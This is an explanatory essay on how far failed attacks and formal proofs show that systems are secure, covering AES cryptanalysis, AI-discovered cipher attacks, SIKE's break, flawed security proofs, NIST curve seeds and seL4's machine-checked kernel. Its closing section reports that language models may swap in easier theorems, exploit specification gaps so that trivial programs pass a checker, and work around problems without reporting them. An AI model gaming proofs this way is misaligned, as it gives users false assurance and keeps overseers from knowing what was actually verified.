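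A failed attack is evidence of a cipher's strength only if it would probably have succeeded against a weak cipher. The failed attacks on AES meet this condition because the same community has broken many other designs. Practical attacks have broken at least 47 of the 183 entries to NIST competitions that Fluri and colleagues collected.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a new cipher has a 10 per cent chance of containing a practical weakness, and that each competent team has a 5 per cent chance of finding any such weakness. If 60 teams search independently and all fail, the probability of a weakness falls to about 0.5 per cent. But the teams read the same papers and use the same methods. If one in five possible weaknesses depends on an idea that none of them has, the probability falls only to 2.6 per cent, and even a thousand more similar teams could not bring it below about 2.2 per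 cent. This is common-cause failure again, because people with the same training can all miss the same weakness, just as flight computers running the same program can all make the same error.

Nobody can count the failed attempts, either. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, writes that ciphers like AES have received thousands of hours of scrutiny, most of it unsuccessful and therefore unpublished. Some researchers may never have tried to break AES, because its reputation persuaded them that it would be a waste of time. A long record of failures may therefore discourage further attempts, even though more failures would make the record more convincing.

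Academics who found a practical attack on AES would have good reason to publish it, since it would make them famous, but an intelligence agency might keep it secret. The IBM designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Academics did not publish it until 1990. The designers had used what they knew to make DES stronger, but the case shows that public research can lag secret research by sixteen years. However, the American government approved AES for its own classified information in 2003. It is unlikely to have done so if the NSA had known of a practical attack that other countries might also find.

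A bridge's service record has an advantage over a cipher's record of failed attacks, because everyone can see that a bridge has fallen, while an agency that could read AES traffic would hide it. The 25-year record therefore supports only the conclusion that people who would have published an attack have not found one, despite strong incentives and a good record against other ciphers.

### AI as a new attacker

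In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced the improved attack on seven rounds, which the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found with almost no human help. The work took about a week and cost roughly $100,000. The first runs found nothing, and the model wrote that AES was the most studied block cipher and "there's nothing easy to find". The search made progress only after a researcher wrote several prompts insisting on new ideas, so the reputation of AES seems to have hindered the model's search as well.

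The attack improves on a method that people had been refining since 2008. The attacker first builds a huge table of fingerprints that the middle rounds of AES can produce, then guesses some bytes of the key, uses them to undo the outer rounds, and checks whether the result is in the table. Each byte the attacker doesn't have to guess reduces the number of guesses by a factor of 256. In 2010 researchers eliminated one byte by using a fingerprint that ignores the order of the data. Claude found a fingerprint that also doesn't depend on the value of a second byte. Computing it in the obvious way takes enough extra work to cancel the gain, but Claude also found several faster ways to compute it. These make the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how one counts the work.

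The fingerprint that makes the new attack possible works because the S-box comes from a simple formula rather than from a random table. The formula is based on taking reciprocals in an arithmetic with 256 numbers. Daemen and Rijmen chose a formula of this kind partly because it keeps the probability of every difference at or below 2⁻⁶, and AES's best proof relies on that limit.

That complicates one of Aumasson's reasons for thinking AI will not break such ciphers, namely that they have no mathematical structure to exploit. That description fits designs like his own BLAKE3, a long sequence of simple operations that do not combine neatly, better than it fits AES. His other reasons are stronger. Most attacks are variations on differential cryptanalysis, which people have explored thoroughly, and progress often depends on experiments rather than clever reasoning. He thinks Mythos's failure to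 find a stronger attack on AES is more significant than the attack it found.

Green also considers the AES result a small step and doubts that anyone can be sure how large the improvement is, because nobody can run the attack. Two researchers at Anthropic spent nearly a month checking what the model had produced in a week. They ran the complete attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), they then tested the attack on the full-sized seven-round version, skipping the two steps that required too much computation, and recovered all 50 keys they tried. A computer-checked proof covers the central identity but not the whole attack.

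AI has made much more progress against ciphers that people had studied less. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of blocks. Anthropic reports that Mythos needs fewer than 2³⁰ and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer, though the company is still working out the details. Fluri and colleagues gave five AI models 191 schemes to attack, and two of the models independently broke the full version of SpoC, a cipher from a NIST competition for small devices. SpoC skips its first scrambling step when the message is empty, which let the models recover the key after two requests. Nobody appears to have noticed this before, although the design had been public for years.

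The same pattern continued through the autumn. In August, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reported that AI agents had found failures in eight published constructions, all in how the designers had used a hard problem rather than in the problem itself. *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (TechNode, 2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese company, released attacks on experimental schemes in November. *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Meta used AI to detect patterns in four rounds of AEGIS-128L, twice as many as before, but found no weakness in the full version. That result bears on AES because the AEGIS ciphers are built mainly from the AES round (Liu, Tian and Yang, *Multidimensional Linear Cryptanalysis of AEGIS*, 2025). As of early December, nobody had reported an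 AI attack on more than seven rounds of AES.

These failed attacks by AI models add to the evidence for AES, but the models learned cryptanalysis from the same papers as human researchers. They are good at combining known methods more thoroughly than people have had time to. If a thorough attempt by a model fails, it is less likely that people have overlooked such a combination. The failure is much weaker evidence against weaknesses that depend on a new idea.

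AI also changes how well a cipher's past record predicts its future. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, a system with 25 years of success and nothing else in its favour has an even chance of surviving another 25. But the value of a cipher's record depends on how much effort people have put into attacking it, not how long it has lasted. If AI increases the yearly effort tenfold, attackers will match the previous 25 years' work in two and a half. The rule is too pessimistic for AES because it ignores the wide trail bounds and the slow progress of attacks on seven rounds. It is a better guide for ciphers that few people have studied.

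The public may also see less of the new effort. Safeguards blocked Fluri's team from testing two of the newest models, and the team tested Mythos 5 only through colleagues at Anthropic. A government with a comparable model would have no reason to announce what it found.

If someone publishes an attack on eight or nine rounds, users will have some warning. They can add rounds or change ciphers, though Fluri and colleagues point out that replacing encryption built into hardware takes years. But they cannot protect messages that an opponent has already recorded, which will become readable as soon as an attack on the full cipher is practical.

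## SIKE and public-key encryption: what a security proof proves

AES works only if the sender and the recipient already share a secret key. A browser contacting a bank's website for the first time shares no key with it, so the two use *public-key* cryptography to agree on one. In the simplest form of this, the bank publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt and keeps a related private key for decrypting. The private key can be calculated from the public one, so security depends on that calculation taking too long for anyone to finish.

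Designers of public-key schemes usually offer a *security reduction*, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a specific problem that mathematicians believe is hard. Cryptographers call this "provable security", and it is probably what people mean when they say that ciphers come with proofs.

### A reduction with small numbers

In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin described a scheme with an unusually simple reduction. The recipient chooses two secret prime numbers and publishes their product, *n*. The sender squares the message, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. If *n* is 77 and the message is 10, the square is 100 and the remainder is 23.

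The numbers 10, 32, 45 and 67 are the only ones below 77 whose squares leave a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. A recipient who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can find all four quickly, and can tell which one is the message if the sender formatted it in an agreed way. For an *n* of 600 digits, nobody knows a practical way to find such numbers without the two primes.

Rabin proved that any practical way of finding them would also be a practical way of factoring *n*. Suppose someone owns a machine that takes a remainder and returns one of the four numbers. The owner can use it to factor 77:

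1. Choose a number at random, say 10, and give the machine the remainder of its square, 23.
2. The machine returns one of the four numbers. It cannot tell which one the owner chose, because all four fit 23 equally well.
3. If it returns 32, subtract 10 to get 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes. (An answer of 45 leads to the other prime, 7.)
4. If it returns 10 or 67, the subtraction reveals nothing, and the owner starts again with another number.

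Each attempt has an even chance of success, so ten attempts in a row would all fail only about once in a thousand times. The arithmetic in step 3 is fast even for enormous numbers. Like Shannon's theorem about the one-time pad, Rabin's result covers attacks that nobody has thought of. But it depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor quickly.

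The result also depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose the recipient decrypts every message that arrives, and an attacker can see the answers. The attacker chooses 10, sends 23, receives 32 and factors *n* by the same steps. The recipient does what the imaginary machine did in the proof, so the attacker can break the scheme by following the proof. Modern schemes mix random data into each message to prevent this, and need longer proofs.

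In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) divide a security proof into four parts: a description of the scheme, a definition of what the attacker can do and what counts as success, an assumption that some problem is hard, and the proof itself. They have found examples of failure in every part. Neal Koblitz is one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and he and Alfred Menezes have criticised security proofs since 2004.

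### SIKE's extra points

In 2017, SIKE's designers entered it in a NIST competition for public-key schemes that would withstand quantum computers. It was based on SIDH, a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo had published in 2011. On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round. On 30 July, Castryck and Decru (2022), two mathematicians at KU Leuven in Belgium, showed in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* how to work out SIKE's secret keys from public information.

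Castryck and Decru's program took about 62 minutes on one processor core to break SIKE's smallest parameter set. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gives about 20 hours for the largest, which was meant to be as hard to break as AES-256. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a smaller practice version, which the program broke in about six minutes. By 8 August, Pope (2022), in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, had described a version of the attack that runs in free software.

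SIKE uses *elliptic curves*. An elliptic curve is the set of points that satisfy an equation like *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. An *isogeny* is a map from one curve to another that preserves addition. Two people, Alice and Bob, start from the same public curve. Alice chooses a secret isogeny and publishes the curve it leads to, and Bob does the same. Each then applies their own secret to the other's curve. Both arrive at essentially the same final curve, from which they derive a shared key. An eavesdropper sees the starting curve and the two published curves, but not the isogenies that connect them.

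Bob's secret belongs to the starting curve, but he has to use it on Alice's. Suppose *P* and *Q* are public points on the starting curve, Bob's secret is the number 5, and the point *P* + 5*Q* determines his isogeny. He needs to know where Alice's map sends that point, but he cannot ask her without revealing the 5. So Alice publishes where her map sends *P* and *Q*. Because the map preserves addition, Bob can add the first result to five times the second to get the point he needs. He publishes two similar points for Alice. The attackers used these extra points.

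Cryptographers already knew that the points might be dangerous. Castryck and Decru list two earlier attacks, one on versions of SIDH with unbalanced parameters and one on people who reused a key while answering doctored messages. SIKE's designers had included a check against the second. But for SIKE's parameters, the best known attack on an ordinary computer was a general search, which would have taken roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps against the smallest parameter set.

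The new attack relies on a 1997 theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani about surfaces built from pairs of elliptic curves. A map from one of these surfaces usually leads to a surface that does not split back into two curves, and the theorem identifies the cases in which it does.

In SIKE's smallest version, one party's secret amounts to 137 successive choices among three options. Trying every combination would take about 10⁶⁵ attempts. The attackers instead guess the first few choices and use the guess and the published points to construct a map between surfaces. The resulting surface splits in two if the guess is right and almost certainly does not if it is wrong. They can therefore confirm the choices a few at a time, like a thief opening a combination lock that clicks whenever one dial is in the right place. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* describes another method, discovered partly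 independently, that recovers the secret map without this step-by-step testing.

None of this contradicted SIKE's security proof. The proof showed that anyone who could break SIKE could also work out Alice and Bob's final curve from what they publish, including the extra points. That is still true, but working out the curve turned out to be easy, because the extra points reveal a secret isogeny and either party's secret is enough to compute the curve. Finding an isogeny without the extra points is a different problem, and 小貫 (2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, notes that the attack does not apply to it. Few people therefore had reason to study the assumption that failed, except to judge SIDH and its relatives. It had survived eleven years of attempts to break it, but mostly by specialists who had not thought of using surfaces.

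Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 and a finalist in the same competition, had failed that February. (A digital signature lets anyone with the public key check that a message came from the holder of the private key.) To forge a Rainbow signature, an attacker has to solve many quadratic equations with many unknowns. The hardest systems of this kind are among the hardest problems in NP, but a Rainbow signer starts with a system that is easy to solve and disguises it. No reduction shows that seeing through the disguise is as hard as solving an ordinary system. Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, found an attack that recovered the private key of the smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop.

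### Wrong proofs

OCB2 had a sounder assumption than SIKE but a faulty proof. It is a method, published in 2004, for encrypting long messages with a block cipher such as AES and adding a tag that reveals tampering. Its proof was supposed to show that anyone who could forge a message could also tell the underlying cipher from a random shuffle. The International Organization for Standardization adopted OCB2 in 2009.

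Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, forged messages after obtaining the encryption of a single, almost entirely known text. Their attack did not reveal the contents of other people's messages, but within weeks Iwata (2018), in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, extended it to do so. AES was unaffected. OCB2 contains a component with its own security proof, which holds only if the designer follows certain technical restrictions. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, explain that OCB2 does not always follow them, which nobody had noticed for fourteen years. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", but added that the later version, OCB3, seemed safe.

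Koblitz and Menezes list ten major security proofs that turned out to be flawed, seven of them from the two leading cryptography conferences. In six cases, at least seven years passed before anyone reported the error in print. They blame the pressure to publish. Conference reviewers work to tight deadlines, and authors usually put the proofs in an appendix that reviewers do not have to read.

A proof can also be correct but describe a system slightly different from the one in use. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on an elliptic curve, and their owner checks that both screens show the same six digits. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure. His version calculated the digits from both coordinates of each point, but real devices used only the first. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker between the devices could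 replace the second coordinate with zero. The digits still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew.

### What the proofs are good for

Koblitz and Menezes want cryptographers to stop using the phrase "provable security" because outsiders take it to mean certainty. They also fear that a proof discourages people from examining a scheme, since there seems to be nothing left to find. There is also little reward for attacking an obscure assumption. If someone solves the supposedly hard problem without breaking the scheme, its designers can publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem.

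Defenders credit these proofs with turning cryptography from an art into a science. Victor Shoup wrote two decades before the 2019 survey that a reduction essentially rules out "all possible shortcuts, even ones we have not yet even imagined". That is accurate for Rabin's scheme if factoring is hard and the attacker can only watch. Because of Rabin's reduction, attackers gain nothing by looking for a weakness in the squaring step, so they can concentrate on factoring, which mathematicians have studied for centuries. SIKE's attackers could also concentrate on the problem its reduction led to, but fewer people had studied that problem.

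Koblitz and Menezes accept much of this. They agree that proofs force designers to be precise, rule out whole classes of attack and let analysts spend their time on what remains. If a designer cannot complete a proof, the obstacle may indicate a real weakness. The two critics even defend treating the scrambled output of a *hash function* as truly random, an idealisation that some theorists distrust. They found that in more than two decades only contrived schemes had failed because of it.

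The signature scheme HAWK, another entry in a NIST competition, shows how a proof can guide an attack. Researchers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could use it to attack the scheme, but they did not know whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found one after about 60 hours of work. For a small version of HAWK, the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to give the intended security.

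### Lattices

NIST's main replacements for the schemes that quantum computers threaten rely on a problem called *learning with errors*. School algebra can recover the unknowns from enough equations such as 3*x* + 5*y* = 9. But nobody knows an efficient way to recover them when there are several hundred unknowns, the arithmetic uses remainders instead of ordinary numbers, and the right-hand side of each equation has a small random error added.

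The computer scientist Oded Regev proved that anyone who could solve typical cases of this problem could use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Most reductions assume that typical cases are hard, so Regev's proof is stronger evidence than usual. Chris Peikert, a specialist in lattice cryptography, wrote that reductions like Regev's give "a hard-and-fast guarantee".

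Koblitz and Menezes object that the guarantee nearly vanishes for keys of a practical size. A reduction may turn a fast attack into only a slow solution of the hard problem, and cryptographers call the ratio of the two running times the *tightness gap*. For Rabin's scheme, the gap is about 2, because the owner of the machine needs two attempts on average. Koblitz, Menezes and their co-authors found that Regev's theorem has a gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ for one reasonable choice of parameters. An attack on learning with errors that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would therefore yield a solution to the lattice problem that took 2⁶⁰⁴ steps. A solution that slow would not surprise anyone, so the theorem cannot rule out the attack.

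Peikert was writing about what happens as keys grow without limit. Regev's theorem makes it less likely that learning with errors has a basic flaw like the one in SIKE, but it is of little help in choosing a key length. Cryptographers base that choice on how much computation the best known attacks require.

In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (10 April 2024), Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum method for some versions of learning with errors. Regev's reduction converts any such method into one for lattice problems, so Chen used it to extend the attack to them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *That IACR preprint* (2024), thought the result would be extremely important if correct, although it would not quite break the main lattice schemes.

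Eight days later Chen added a note that step 9 of the algorithm contained a bug, "which I don't know how to fix", and thanked the people who had found it. Experts caught this error in about a week, whereas the one in OCB2 went unnoticed for fourteen years. An attack on the world's next encryption standards gets more attention than a proof that an existing method is safe, but users depend just as much on such proofs. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, had not been surprised by Chen's original announcement, because he thought lattice schemes had received far too little analysis.

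### Using more than one problem

Cryptographers now guard against such surprises by using *hybrid* schemes. Two computers agree on one secret with an old method and another with a new one, then combine them into a single key. An attacker needs both secrets to find the key. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they paired it with an established elliptic-curve method. Anyone who recorded that traffic can now recover the SIKE secret, but still needs the elliptic-curve secret to read the traffic.

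Hybrids give less protection against quantum computers. If someone builds a large enough one, the elliptic-curve half will give no protection, and the traffic's security will depend on the newer half alone. NIST has therefore also chosen schemes based on different problems. In August 2024 NIST (2024) finalised its first three post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, also for signatures, relies only on hash functions. In 2025 NIST selected HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

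In October 2026 NIST issued its final plan for moving to post-quantum cryptography, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which also covers hybrid schemes. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates elliptic-curve schemes and the older RSA system after 2030, whatever the key length. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that US federal agencies have a transition deadline in 2031.

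### Seeds from a clock

For most of their history, the elliptic-curve standards that NIST is phasing out contained unexplained values. People who use elliptic curves for signatures have to agree on a curve, and NIST published a set of curves in 2000. To show that nobody had chosen a curve for a hidden weakness, the standard included a 20-byte *seed* for each one. Hashing the seed gave one of the numbers in the curve's equation.

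This arrangement stopped anyone from starting with a weak curve and working backwards to a seed. But someone who secretly knew of a weakness could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. The NSA had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out that suspicion was reasonable because the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

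The best available explanation came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, who recalled hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateurs tried to find the phrase, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for it. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. The model solved it in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026).

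Solinas's memory was wrong. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains that the NSA's program generated the seeds with an ordinary random-number function, initialized with the computer's clock time. The program tried each successive group of 20 bytes as a seed and rejected those that gave an unsuitable curve. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd attempt in a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda wrote his own program and got the same seeds, which can't be a coincidence because each seed has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values.

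The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Valsorda suggests that its program may have had a bug. Even if the agency could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had only about a billion options, or 2³⁰. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weak curve that needed about 2⁷⁰ options, so Valsorda considers that method ruled out.

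A billion options would still have been enough to find a weak curve if, say, one in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about. The evidence against such a weakness is the same as before the discovery. Specialists have studied these curves for more than 25 years without finding one. Koblitz and Menezes argued in 2015 that this record already made a planted flaw implausible, and most practitioners had trusted the curves without knowing where the seeds came from. Valsorda now recommends the curves over their main rival, Curve25519, though they are due to be replaced in a few years.

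## The seL4 kernel and other software with machine-checked proofs

A security reduction depends on some problem being hard, which usually nobody has proved. Proofs about ordinary programs don't need such an assumption. A program's text determines what it does, provided the computer carries out the instructions correctly, so people can prove theorems about the program itself. In 2009 a team in Sydney did this for seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel is probably the best example of a designed system with a formal guarantee.

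A *kernel* is the part of an operating system with unrestricted control of the hardware. It determines which program runs next and which memory each program may use, so one mistake in it can expose everything else on the machine. seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel that leaves as much work as possible, including the control of disks and network cards, to programs outside it. It has 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written for a particular processor), compared with tens of millions of lines in Linux.

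### What the team proved

To prove a program correct, someone first has to write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program should do. The specification for a sorting program must require the output to be in order and to contain exactly the items that went in. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification defines the effect of every request a program can make, but not how the kernel carries it out. A more detailed version, based on a working prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third version is the C code. The team proved that the C code does only what the detailed version allows, and that the detailed version does only what the abstract specification allows.

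Suppose, to simplify, that the specification keeps a set of programs waiting to run, and the C code stores them as a chain in memory, with each entry pointing to the next. The chain *s* represents the set σ if it contains every member once and nothing else. The team then has to prove the following for each operation:

if *s* represents σ, and the code changes *s* to *s*′, then the specification allows some change from σ to σ′ such that *s*′ represents σ′.

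If the chain represents the set at the start, it still does after any number of operations. The theorem covers every sequence of requests, including those from malicious programs.

Most of the work went into proving *invariants*, facts that must be true before and after every operation. For example, if each entry in a linked list points to both the next entry and the previous one, the team has to show that no operation in the kernel leaves those links broken. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80 per cent of the effort in the first of the two stages.

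As long as the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 cannot crash, get stuck in an endless loop or let a malformed request overwrite its memory, however clever the attacker. AES has no such proof, so its users have to infer its strength from failed attacks.

The proof is also *machine-checked*. People wrote it, and a program called Isabelle verified every step. A smaller, simpler program can check the result again. Machine checking does not rely on readers to find errors like the one in OCB2's security proof, which went unnoticed for fourteen years.

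### Twenty-five person-years

The seL4 proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, which is about 27 lines of proof per line of verified code. The project took about 25 person-years. Writing the kernel took 2.2 of them and the proof took about 20, nine of which went into tools and libraries.

Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to take eight person-years, including the proof, about twice the estimated effort of writing seL4 in the ordinary way with no special assurance. seL4 sent messages between programs almost as fast as a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code, taking 224 processor cycles rather than 206, though the proof did not yet cover the fast version of seL4's message-sending code.

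Before the team began checking the C code in earnest, students using the kernel in projects and engineers starting to adapt it to another processor had found 16 defects. Work on the proof uncovered another 144, or one for every 60 lines of C. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or updates made in one place but not another. In one case the hardware returned 255 to signal that no device needed attention, but one piece of code checked for zero. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

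The team had found the deeper mistakes earlier, when it compared the detailed design with the abstract specification. That comparison led to about 500 changes, roughly half of which corrected errors in the design or its algorithms.

Later changes to the kernel require changes to the proof. When the team added a request that combined several existing ones, the code took a day and the proof less than a week. A group of larger features, including interrupts, took up to two person-years to prove.

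### What the proof takes for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that remain:

- The hardware works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct. It handles entry to and exit from the kernel and manages the processor's caches.
- The 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in the right initial state.
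- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. Their drivers therefore need proofs of their own.
- The kernel's own view of memory behaves in a standard way. The team proved the conditions it thought necessary for this, but nothing in the machine check forces that list of conditions to be complete.
- Secrets can leak only through the channels in the model. This matters only for the proof about confidentiality, and the foundation knows the assumption to be false, because the model leaves out timing.

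The specification could also be wrong. Klein and colleagues acknowledge a cynic's complaint that the code might have the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third as long as the C code when both are in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice its mistakes.

The foundation argues that a complete list of assumptions replaces thousands of lines of code with a few small pieces that someone can examine. That is true of the assembly and start-up code, which an expert could read in a few days, but much less true of the hardware, which is one line in the list but may contain billions of transistors. Chip designers do prove properties of small circuits. One team's proof that a high-precision division circuit was correct took seven and a half hours of computing. For whole chips, designers still rely mainly on simulation with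 random inputs.

The theorem would also no longer apply to the kernel if a cosmic ray changed a value in memory. The foundation accepts that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", which is close to Dickson's general objection to proofs about AI. But seL4's theorem still covers the part that a programmer controls, where all 144 defects were.

### seL4 in 2026

In 2009 the team had to assume that the compiler, the program that translates C into machine code, made no mistakes. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, points out that the compiler they use has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs. It may also interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proof. On some processors an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Heiser (2021) announced this result for RISC-V, the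 first 64-bit processor design to have such a proof, in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*.

The researchers also proved that the specification prevents a program from changing data without permission (*integrity*) or learning it without permission (*confidentiality*). The seL4 Foundation reported in 2026 that the company Proofcraft had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, after earlier proofs of correctness and integrity.

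The seL4 proofs do not yet cover the start-up code or the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, and proofs for a version with extra real-time features are unfinished, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*. Researchers are also trying to prove that programs cannot leak secrets through timing, the kind of leak that exposes AES keys in badly written software. Sison's *Where are we with time protection?* reports partial results.

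seL4 comes in many configurations, and only some have proofs. In July 2024 the developers fixed a bug that let an ordinary program crash the kernel, as the seL4 Foundation's *Revision History for seL4* records. The kernel had tried to use a memory address that pointed to nothing, which the 2009 theorem rules out. But the bug occurred only on machines that combined several processor cores with support for virtual machines, and nobody had verified that combination. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 does not give someone a verified kernel, and that building on a verified kernel does not give them a verified system.

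### Random tests of a verified compiler

If a proof is correct, people who look for bugs in the verified part should find none. Two groups with no stake in the proofs have tested this on other verified software.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah published a test of C compilers. Their program, Csmith, generated random C programs that each had only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the output. If the results differed, at least one compiler had produced wrong code. Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main free compilers.

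They also tested CompCert, a compiler by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy. Leroy had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, an early stage that his proof did not cover. After Leroy fixed them, the Utah group spent about six years of processor time looking for more wrong-code bugs and found none, which they could not say of any other compiler.

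They found another fault in CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The instruction that reserves temporary memory has 16 bits for the amount, so it can go no lower than −32,768, but CompCert produced one with −44,432. The model had left out the limit, so the proof was valid only for a PowerPC without it. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so the fault did no harm.

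This is good evidence because the test had found such bugs in every other compiler. Random programs may miss mistakes that only a deliberate search would uncover, but in the verified stages the proof also covers the programs that would expose those mistakes.

### Sixteen bugs outside the proofs

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified *distributed systems*, in which several computers cooperate and must give consistent answers even if some of them fail. The researchers read the code, tested it and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

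| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

One system's proof assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice, although the system's network protocol allows duplicates. One specification failed to require that each request be carried out exactly once. One tool treated a crash of the proving software as a successful proof.

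All three systems were research projects with far fewer users than a commercial database, so the 16 bugs are weak evidence of how often verified systems fail in general. It is more informative that none of the bugs were in the protocols. Protocols that keep several computers in agreement are notoriously hard to get right, because messages can arrive in many different orders.

In CompCert, the distributed systems and seL4, proof removed the errors in the parts it covered. The remaining errors were in the assumptions, the specifications, the tools and the unverified code next to the proved part. Engineers therefore know where to concentrate their testing, but they still have to do it, because a perfect protocol does not protect users from a broken interface. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) includes a keynote by Anjana Rajan on the related problem that a whole system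 may remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proven.

### Having AI write the proofs

Such proofs have stayed rare because they take so much labor. Few companies would spend 20 person-years verifying 7,500 lines of code, as the seL4 project did, and even airliner software can gain approval under DO-178C without a proof. But seL4's abstract specification took only about four person-months. If AI could do most of the remaining work, far more software could have a proof.

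In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark describes "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. The person doesn't need to read either, because a checker of about 300 lines can verify the proof. In his group's tests, AI models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. When people supplied the program and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

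These figures are from November 2025, and Tegmark expected them to improve soon. A low success rate matters less for proofs than for ordinary code, because the checker rejects a bad proof and the AI can try again. Verifying a whole kernel is harder than most test problems, though, since a new feature may disturb any of 150 invariants.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that AI agents have made such proofs practical, especially in Lean, a language and proof checker that Amazon's cloud division already uses to verify software that controls access. People would check "the short, human-readable end of an argument" and the machine would check the rest. The British government research agency ARIA is funding tools for "fleets of AI agents" to produce verified software and designs, according to its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis*. One of the programme's open questions is how to widen the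 range of systems that people can model and specify.

The specification becomes more important when an AI does the work. Language models sometimes replace the statement they were supposed to prove with an easier one, without showing that the two are equivalent. A person can prevent this by setting the statement in advance, but the AI may still exploit a gap in it. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a human programmer would know that the output must also contain the original items. An AI looking for the easiest acceptable proof may instead write a program that always returns an empty list, and the checker will approve it.

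People also learn about a design by trying to prove it correct. The Sydney team found about 250 design errors because they had to understand why steps of the proof failed. If an AI works around such problems without reporting them, its users get the proof but may not learn that they asked it to prove the wrong thing.

### Could Lean certify a bridge?

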